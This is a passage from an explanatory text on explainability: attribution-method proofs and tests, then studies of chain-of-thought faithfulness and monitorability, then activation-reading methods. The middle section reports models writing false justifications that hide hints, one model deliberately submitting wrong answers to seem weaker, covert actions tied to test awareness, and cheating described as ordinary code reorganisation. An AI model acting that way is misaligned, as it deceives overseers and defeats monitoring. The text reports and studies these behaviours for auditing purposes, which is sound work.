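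Their list for counterfactuals leaves out the distance measure and the random starting points, both of which can change the result. For the refused homeowner, a fuller record would contain:

- the model version, a saved copy of the model and the approval threshold;
- her data as the model received them, after any cleaning or rescaling;
- the reference cases themselves, or the dataset and the rule that selected them;
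- the explanation method and the version of its software;
- the settings, which for LIME are the number of copies, the kernel width and the maximum number of inputs, and for a counterfactual are the distance measure and the limits on what may change;
- the random seed, which is the number that fixes a computer's supposedly random choices;
- the full results, and the rules that turned them into the reasons in her letter.

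An explanation depends on its reference cases, which are easy to overlook. Sudjianto and Burakov compared each refused applicant with 50 people whose scores fell in a narrow band on the passing side of the threshold. If the bank later rescales its scores, different people may fall inside the band, and the main reason given for a refusal may change even though the model ranks everyone as before. Recording only that an applicant was "compared with applicants who just passed" would not be enough to repeat the calculation.

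A saved seed lets an auditor reproduce the bank's explanation exactly, but the bank may still have tried several seeds first. The auditor should also run the method with new seeds. If the main reason changes from run to run, the reason in the applicant's letter depended partly on chance.

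## Proofs and tests of explanations for predictive models

An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong about the model. Such errors are hard to find because nobody can check an explanation by reading a complex model directly. Researchers have instead used mathematical proofs, and experiments on models they had altered so that they knew what a correct explanation should show.

### What Shapley values cannot tell an applicant

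Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some widely used attribution methods can do no better than guessing at simple questions about how a model responds to an input. The paper, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness, which is another name for local accuracy: the contributions add up to the full difference from the reference score.
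- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution is the same as if the model used that input alone.

Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's rate of change along a path from a reference case to the case being explained.

The theorem concerns how the score changes close to the applicant's own values. An applicant who wants advice needs to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score, and an auditor who suspects that the model uses an input it should ignore needs to know whether changing that input affects the score at all.

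The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose the bank scores people only on monthly income, the applicant earns 2,000 pounds and scores 30, and the average score is 40. Completeness fixes income's contribution at −10. Between 1,800 and 2,200 pounds, scores rise with income in one version of the model and fall in another. If scores elsewhere keep the average at 40, both versions give −10, so the applicant can't tell from this number whether a pay rise would help her. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

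Suppose an auditor uses any rule to turn an attribution into the answer "rises" or "falls". By the theorem, her chances of being right about the rising model and the falling model on which her rule does worst add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1 (½ + ½), as does always answering "rises" (1 + 0).

The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that some reference cases lie outside that range. It also assumes that the type of model can behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually can, but a linear formula that adds a fixed number of points per pound of income can't, and Shapley values describe such a formula correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, which isn't complete, or to counterfactual explanations, which come from running the model on the changed record.

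A worst case may never occur in practice, because training doesn't pick at random from everything a network could compute, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a family of simple curves, they proved that an attribution's sign gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. To find the true answers, they changed one input at a time in small steps. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. On the five datasets of tables, LIME and plain gradients (the output's rate of change at the applicant's exact values) sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, no method clearly beat guessing.

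None of this makes Shapley values an incorrect way to divide up a score. "Your income counted against you" can be an accurate reason for a refusal even when earning a little more would not help. A refusal letter that lists reasons from Shapley values should not present those reasons as advice.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which question needs an answer, and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For an auditor who wants to know whether a score reacts to one input, they give the chance of detecting a reaction after *n* random changes as

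1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))^*n*

Here *ε* is the smallest change in the score that matters, *δ* is how far she varies the input, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the score can change. If a 5% change in the input has to move the score by 1%, and *L* is 1, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the reaction, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows quickly when inputs have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the paper estimates roughly 20,000 runs. The formula assumes that the score has no sudden jumps, so it doesn't apply to models made of decision trees. The birthplace check described earlier, which changes only that one input, is a simple case of the same approach.

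### Explanations that survive the destruction of the model

Saliency maps, which are attributions for images, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these maps depend on the model at all by replacing the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that describes the network's reasoning should change.

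Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer, changed when the weights were randomized. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Such a map of a bird looks convincing because a person would expect a classifier to use the bird's outline.

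Integrated Gradients maps still showed the bird after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs were scrambled, so pixels that had counted for the answer now often counted against it. A reader who saw only the brightness of the map would have missed the change.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than guessing on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each picture, even though the networks had not learned to recognise digits.

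Two replies in 2021 changed how to interpret these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* ran the test on eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* objected that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. The paper therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and on these both Guided BackProp and plain gradients passed.

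The test is therefore less decisive against Guided BackProp than it first appeared, but researchers still use it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to the maps of a new image classifier. A faithful explanation must depend on the model's weights, but an explanation can depend on them and still be wrong, so the test is best treated as a minimum requirement.

### When methods disagree about the same decision

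Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had found that the methods disagreed. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each counted for or against the result. Almost none compared the methods' numerical scores, which are on different scales.

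The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, and worse still for a classifier of news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions. For images, the results depended on whether the inputs were large patches or single pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top patches, but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method had almost no correlation for pixels.

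In a further study, 25 people from universities and companies saw pairs of explanations of the same COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and almost another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, which makes it a poor way to discover that a model has learned something unexpected. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used some measure of faithfulness. The paper's statement that 86% of practitioners relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do is based on 12 of these 14 people.

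A disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between methods to how they divide the effect of an interaction and how they treat correlated inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense until people agree on what the numbers should mean. They want authors to publish those assumptions with the result. Doing so would resolve some disputes about the bank's letters.

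A bank can't settle the remaining disputes simply by keeping whichever explanation is more faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different measures can put the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a model starts at 50 points, subtracts 20 if either of two records shows a late payment, and subtracts 5 for high debt. An applicant with both records and high debt scores 25. One measure removes the input that an explanation names and checks how much the score changes:

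- Removing one late-payment record changes nothing, because the other remains.
- Removing the debt raises the score by 5, so this measure favours debt as the explanation.

Another measure keeps only the named input and checks how close the score stays to 25:

- Keeping one late-payment record gives 30, which is 5 points away.
- Keeping only the debt gives 45, which is 20 points away, so this measure favours the late payment.

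Tests of this kind also need a neutral value to replace whatever they remove. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of attribution methods for images depends heavily on which value is used.

Agreement between explanation methods is still useful. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations, treats it as evidence that a result doesn't come from the quirks of one method, but not as proof that the result is correct. The evidence is weaker if the methods are closely related, as LIME and SHAP are. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. A bank that did this could no longer offer the agreement as an independent check, because it would have trained the model to produce it. Research that Krishna and colleagues cite also found that a developer can build a model whose explanations look harmless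 while it decides on other grounds.

### False cues that nobody knows to look for

In one well-known success, explanations showed that Ribeiro and colleagues' program sorted online posts by words in the message headers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how far such successes can be trusted by planting false cues in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every training X-ray of a hand from a child before puberty, so that a network could learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. The other cues were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

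The researchers confirmed that the networks relied on the cue by adding it to images that each network had put in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue. Networks for which under 10% switched served as clean comparisons.

Four attribution methods highlighted the tag when an image contained it. For the dog photographs, the faulty networks' maps had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.88 to a map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. The clean networks ignored the tag, but their maps still scored 0.73 to 0.81, so a reader who saw the tag highlighted couldn't have told a faulty network from a clean one. The gap was somewhat wider for the hand X-rays, with 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty networks and 0.46 to 0.61 for clean ones. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

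An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag has a harder problem, because she may look only at images without it. On such images, three of the four methods gave rather different maps for the faulty and clean networks. But she would rarely have a clean network for comparison, and the maps couldn't highlight a tag that the images didn't contain. In a study with 200 people, no method led participants who hadn't been warned about the cue to clearly reject the faulty models.

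Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can help confirm a specific suspicion about a visible cue if the engineer chooses images that contain the cue and generates explanations for the class it is supposed to indicate. One method, TCAV, which measures a network's reliance on a concept the user names, detected the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms. A simpler test, which gives a more direct answer, is to paste the suspected tag onto other images and count how many predictions change, as the researchers did to check their networks.

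Later work has looked for ways to find cues that nobody suspects:

- Comparing models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how far explanations differ between models with and without a cue, and argues that some methods may detect unknown cues after all. This helps researchers compare methods, but an engineer with one model has nothing to compare it with.
- Comparing many maps. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a technique that sorts large numbers of maps into groups and picks out unusual ones. It has revealed, for instance, that a classifier recognised horses partly by photographers' watermarks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds statistical tests over a whole dataset, since most earlier analyses went image by image.
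- Going back to the training data. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to use a planted red patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. GradCAM could not show a patch that was missing from the picture. Tracing the error back to the most influential training image, and then to the pixels that mattered in it, did reveal the patch.

The 2022 result concerns people reading a few maps at a time, as most readers of a report would. The horse example shows that people can still discover the unexpected, and an auditor with access to thousands of explanations, or to the training data, has a better chance of doing so.

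Researchers have also extended planted tests into benchmarks. *XAI-Units* (Lee and Wong, 2025) provides models generated by a program, so their inner workings are known. Each model has one type of behaviour, such as an interaction or a sudden jump. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found that no attribution method was best in every setting, and warns against choosing one by reputation. *Hide and Seek* (2026) strengthened a planted shortcut in steps, so that networks relied less and less on the real content of the images. The importance scores for that content should have fallen, but with one version of a concept-based method they rose on photographs of faces (a correlation of −0.84) and showed no reliable trend on another dataset. These results support the older finding that a method can work on one task and fail on the next. A bank that wants evidence about its own letters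 could plant a cue in a copy of its model, perhaps by making an irrelevant field predict default, and check how often the letters mention that field.

### Stability checks

Anyone with access to a model can test an explanation by repeating it under slightly different conditions, because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes running SHAP twice to explain why a loan applicant was refused, with the same model and data each time. The first run gave the amount of credit, existing credit lines and length of the loan as the main reasons. The second gave savings, the state of her current account and credit history. The results differed because SHAP usually estimates Shapley values from samples, here 100 randomly drawn reference cases, a number common in the software's tutorials.

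Changes of this kind were widespread across four datasets and several types of model, even when the model was very confident in its prediction. The top reason could change even when the overall distance between two sets of numbers was small, so a report should state how often the top reasons stay the same. Replacing the reference cases with a few averaged ones made runs more alike, but could move them away from the result for the full set of reference cases.

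*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. A bank whose model has ten inputs can avoid most of this variation by fixing its reference cases and calculating Shapley values exactly. With a larger model, it can at least repeat the estimate. In the slowest setting that Hwang and colleagues report, 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so five runs for one refusal letter would take under a minute.

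Retraining a model with a new random seed can also change its explanations. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) used 20 seeds and compared the five most important inputs overall between every pair of seeds. The overlap, meaning the number of shared inputs divided by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists, averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for two models built from decision trees but 0.38 for a neural network. Between different types of model it averaged 0.44, or about three inputs in common out of five, although their accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also found that models that make the same predictions can get different SHAP attributions.

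In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that some of this is unavoidable when inputs are closely correlated. Suppose two equally accurate models rank income and debt in opposite orders. A ranking that follows each model will change when the bank retrains, while a fixed ranking will be false for one of the two. The only alternative is to declare a tie. The argument is sound, but the larger claims need more caution. The preprint reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and no other group appears to have repeated the survey. It also describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, though SHAP has both.

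Their remedy is to average attributions over 25 or more retrained models. The average would help an auditor who wants to know whether the data support ranking income above debt. It does not suit the applicant's letter, because only one of those models refused her, and both the GDPR and Regulation B require the reasons the lender actually used.

A change in the main reason means something different in each check:

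| What the bank changes | What it keeps fixed | What a new main reason would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the explanation method | Model, applicant, settings | The reason in the letter depends partly on chance |
| Reference cases | Model, applicant, method | The reason holds only for a particular comparison, which the letter should state |
| Explanation method | Model, applicant | The methods measure different things, or at least one is inaccurate |
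| Seed used to train the model | Data, type of model, explanation method | The reason may be true of this model but not of equally accurate ones |

For the refused homeowner who scored 30, the bank could report that high debt was the main reason for three of the four reference cases, and that LIME gave the same reason at every kernel width. These checks would miss an error that every run shares, as when Guided BackProp still produced the same image of a bird for a network with random weights. The bank should therefore also print the scores it gets when it changes her record directly.

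## Experiments on language models' own accounts of their reasoning

The bank can test its loan model by changing an applicant's record and reading the new score. An auditor can test the invoice agent in a similar way, but the agent also produces its own explanation in words, which the loan model never does.

The agent explains its decision in a chain of thought before it cancels the payment, and again afterwards if a manager asks why it did so. The chain of thought can influence the cancellation because a language model writes a few letters or a word at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text so far. The model writes the later explanation from the transcript, too late to have influenced the cancellation, and a different model with the same transcript could write one that sounds just as good.

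Many researchers treat the chain of thought as an explanation anyway. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against this and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where a wrong explanation could hurt someone.

### What users see

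Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) traces this practice to o1, an early OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. Ordinary users got a summary, but developers did not, even though they paid for every word of the reasoning. According to the article, OpenAI feared that publishing the reasoning would create pressure to train the model to write only acceptable thoughts, which could remove the evidence that monitors look for. It also wanted to stop competitors from training cheaper models on the text.

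According to the same article, in June 2025 OpenAI provided a summary of its models' reasoning, Anthropic showed the full reasoning, and DeepSeek showed all users the full reasoning of its R1 model. Companies can change these policies, so a report should state whether it quotes the full reasoning or a summary, and when its author obtained the text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model through the interface that customers use. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the model's reasoning summaries were missing. AISI warned that if this continued after release, it could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries.

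Summarising can also introduce errors. If the invoice agent wrote 3,000 words of reasoning and the company received 80, the sentence about a duplicate invoice might be the summariser's wording. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* noted that no tool existed to check how faithful such summaries were. Outside evaluators can also have limited access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. It had no access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

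### Adding a hint to a question

In the standard test of a chain of thought, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours C. If the model changes its answer to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. They then report the share of these changed answers where the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they wrote sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the model's answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it. This ruled out the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

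In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two newer models by giving them hints. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gives their results. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints. This is worse than an omission because it gives anyone who checks the reasoning a wrong explanation. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

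A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some answers that match a hint would have occurred without it. Suppose a model chooses C in 20% of runs without the hint and 70% with it. The hint accounts for the extra 50 points, or about 71% of the C answers (50/70). A model that was completely open about the hint would therefore mention it in only about 71% of the hinted runs where it chose C, and it would be unfair to count the rest as concealment. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's tests use this ratio.

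Chance can also make a useless hint look effective. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the hint does nothing, the model will still answer C more often with the hint on roughly half the questions. Counting these questions would make the model appear to hide an influence the hint never had.

Guan and colleagues therefore use 18 runs of each kind to decide whether a question counts, and the other 12 to calculate its score. A question counts only if the difference between how often the model chooses an answer with and without the hint is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. If the model chose C in 3 of 18 runs without the hint and 11 of 18 with it, the difference is 44 percentage points and the limit is about 28, so the question counts. If it chose C in only 5 of 18 runs with the hint, the difference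 is 11 points and the limit is about 27, so the question doesn't count. The score needs separate runs because the runs that put a question over the limit probably overstate the difference by chance.

This correction changed the result of one of OpenAI's tests, which had appeared to show a model's reasoning becoming less informative late in training. Under the stricter rule, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified from about training step 600 onwards. That left too few to measure, and the apparent decline was noise.

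In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test, arguing that reasoning can omit a hint without being unfaithful. A hint that the answer is C might lead a model to try the method that produces C, and its reasoning could then describe that method accurately. The paper reports that for some models, other measures judged faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test.

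The objection makes it harder to call a model's reasoning unfaithful on this evidence, but an auditor still can't rely on that reasoning to reveal what influenced the model. For example, if a supplier's foreign name made the agent search harder for a matching invoice, its reasoning could describe the search accurately without revealing that the name mattered.

### Predicting what the model will do next

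An auditor can also test a written explanation's simulatability by asking a person or another language model to predict from it what the audited model will do with new inputs. The audited model may have written the explanation before or after making its decision.

Suppose the invoice agent says afterwards, "I cancel an invoice when its number and amount match an earlier one." The auditor prepares 20 new invoices, and a reader who has seen this explanation correctly predicts what the agent does with 18 of them. Another reader, who hasn't seen it, gets 17 right by common sense. The difference is only one prediction, which could easily be luck.

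An explanation could also predict well without being faithful, like Rudin's false rule about race. The agent might compare suppliers and amounts but ignore invoice numbers. The stated rule would then be false, but it would still predict every action correctly if every duplicate among the 20 test invoices matched an earlier invoice on supplier, amount and number, and the other invoices matched on none of these.

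The auditor therefore needs cases where the stated rule and other likely rules would lead to different actions. For example, a monthly rent bill has the same supplier and amount each time but a new bill number. If the agent cancels it, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. If the agent pays it, she has ruled out one alternative, but many remain. She should run each case several times, because a prediction can also fail when the agent behaves inconsistently.

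### Tasks that need written reasoning

A hint such as "an expert favours C" requires no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything down. Some researchers therefore think hint tests are a poor guide to harder tasks, where the model may need its written reasoning to succeed.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) agrees that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but concludes from experiments that the text may still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model plan and remember intermediate steps. A model that needs to write down a result to use it later leaves evidence, even if the text is not a full account of its reasoning.

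OpenAI takes a similar view and measures *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can work out what a model did from its reasoning or actions. Reasoning can be hard to monitor because it leaves out relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. Monitorable reasoning doesn't have to be completely faithful. In Guan and colleagues' example, a model doing long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation. They consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure.

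The tests ask three kinds of question:

- Influence: after researchers add a hint or make another change, can the monitor tell whether it affected the answer?
- Method: when a maths problem has only a few possible solutions, can the monitor tell which steps the model took?
- Behaviour: in a coding task, for instance, can the monitor tell whether the model cheated to get a good score?

The researchers vary whether the monitor sees the reasoning, the actions and final outputs, or both. The basic score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. In OpenAI's results, scores generally rise as the reasoning gets longer, and monitors that can read the reasoning do much better than those that see only actions.

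*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) offers an easier method. A language model rates chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Leading models at the time scored highly on both measures when tested on difficult benchmarks. But a chain of thought that sets out a complete solution could get full marks for coverage even if the model reached its answer some other way. The paper recommends separate tests for models that deliberately evade monitoring.

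Editing a model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence that the reasoning affects what the model does. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models sometimes wrote that they suspected they were being tested. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed these remarks, and fewer when they added such remarks. In the same study, one model wrote down all ten correct answers to a test, then submitted only five and deliberately made two of those wrong. From its final answers alone, it would have seemed bad at the task.

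### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The argument that models need their written reasoning is weaker for newer models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the decline comes from shorter reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra wrote less, often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When Astra reasoned at length, most of the gap disappeared.

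The gap remained in two of the tests, including Patient Opinion, which uses health questions. Material the researchers added changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified those answers on grounds that appeared independent of the material. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledged the material more often than Sol's did. A report that quoted only Astra's reasoning would have left out its final answers, which were more honest.

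Astra's wording could also be misleading. In coding tasks that gave the models an incentive to cheat, Sol tended to write openly about bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate. An invoice agent with the same habit might describe an unrequested cancellation as tidying the payment queue. Some other apparent differences between the two models were mistakes by the monitor or the grader, which OpenAI discovered only by reading individual runs.

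Astra can also do much more than Sol without written reasoning. AISI estimated that, under this condition, Astra solves half of the maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this kind of measure had doubled roughly every year. Astra's figure is about three doublings above Sol's.

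The scratchpad argument gives a reader the least reassurance about simple decisions like the one about the cancelled payment, because a model that can solve a half-hour maths problem without notes hardly needs them to compare two invoices. OpenAI has found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it similarly thinks the risk of evading monitors may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

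Researchers disagree about how much Astra's design contributes to the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", repeating part of its internal computation before it writes the next piece of text, so some of its reasoning never appears in words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the first press report on this had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited the technique. Inc. Russia describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra that links the decline to the models' growing abilities, their architecture, their training and the wish to save computing power. A smaller model that writes long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a company with millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the larger, less readable one.

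AISI could generally understand Astra's full reasoning, though the style was compressed and more phrases had no clear meaning. It also found that Astra followed instructions about how its reasoning should read in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. A quotation from a model's reasoning may therefore reflect what somebody asked the model to write. If a company told its agent to justify every step in terms of company policy, a report that quotes the agent should include that instruction.

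More text does not always help the monitor, either. Exame describes a simulated security test in which AISI used a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to check GPT-6 Astra's runs for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the runs with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of runs nor the cause. AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning.

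This result conflicts with OpenAI's own finding that monitors generally do better when they can read the reasoning, and we can't tell how much weight to give it without knowing the number of runs. Still, it suggests that, as a precaution, auditors should judge an agent's actions before reading its explanation of them, then note whether the explanation changed their minds.

Some influences may never appear in the reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts scored highly for internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice.

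### What a report can claim about quoted reasoning

Suppose a report on the cancelled payment quotes the agent's chain of thought: "this invoice is a duplicate, so I should protect the company from paying twice". Each claim that the report might make about this sentence needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote this before it cancelled the payment | The full transcript, with the model's version and instructions |
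| Writing it affected the cancellation | Repeated runs from the same point, with the sentence removed or changed |
| The apparent duplicate affected the cancellation | Repeated runs with an invoice that clearly isn't a duplicate |
| Nothing else affected it | No test can establish this |

Only the first claim follows from the quotation, and it would not follow from a summary. The report should label summaries as such, and also label anything the agent wrote in reply to a later question.

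The other tests need a safe copy of the payment system and enough runs to rule out chance. Say the agent cancels the payment in 18 of 20 runs with the original invoice, but in 2 of 20 when the invoice clearly isn't a duplicate. The report can then state that the apparent duplicate made a cancellation much more likely. If removing the sentence from the reasoning makes no difference, the agent's stated reason was correct, but the agent did not need to write it down to act on it.

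A factor's absence from the agent's stated reasoning is much weaker evidence than its presence. If the reasoning never mentions the supplier's nationality, nationality may still have played a part, since models have repeatedly failed to mention hints that changed their answers. To find out, the auditor would have to change the supplier's name and country and run the agent again. If she has not done this, the report should state that nobody has tested whether nationality played a part.

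## Methods that read a language model's internal activations

If the invoice agent's written reasoning never mentions a supplier's nationality, an auditor with access to the model can still look for the influence of nationality in the activations. A language model processes text in successive stages called layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Nobody can read these numbers directly, so every method has to convert them into something readable, and the conversion can introduce errors.

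| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A short list of "features", each with a strength | Read the texts that activate a feature; strengthen or remove it |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and the model's answer | A diagram of which features affected which | Change a feature and see whether later ones change as predicted |
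| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A few short paragraphs | Rebuild the activation from the text; edit the text and use it to alter the model |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | A ranked list of single tokens | Exchange one token's share of the activation for another's |

### Features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that describes an activation as the sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from many activations. For an activation *h* and dictionary items *d*ᵢ with strengths *f*ᵢ, training tries to make this quantity small:

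‖*h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

The first part measures the error in the sum. The second penalises long descriptions, and *λ* sets how heavily. In a toy case, the activation (2, 0, 3) could be written as 2 × (1, 0, 1) plus 1 × (0, 0, 1).

Researchers call the items features. Training doesn't name them, so someone has to read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those passages have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning about judging BERT's neurons by the sentences that activate them most also applies to features.

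A list of features describes one moment in the computation. An attribution graph links features to trace how a model got from a particular prompt to its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, used these graphs to study a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked it for 36 + 59, it answered 95. In the graph, one path estimated the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and the two combined to give 95.

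When asked how it did this, the model described the method taught in schools: add the 6 and the 9, carry the one, then add the tens. This doesn't match the computation in the graph, although the explanation is plausible and the method would produce the right answer. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the model learned to explain addition from what people write about it, and learned separately how to add.

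The graph is also incomplete. The researchers used graphs to form hypotheses, which they then tested by altering features and observing the effect. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The early graphs didn't show how the model chose which earlier parts of the text to draw on, but later versions have begun to include this.

### Natural language autoencoders

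Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method whose output is ordinary prose. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close match, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them. Both try to reduce the average of

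‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the result as a score. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1.

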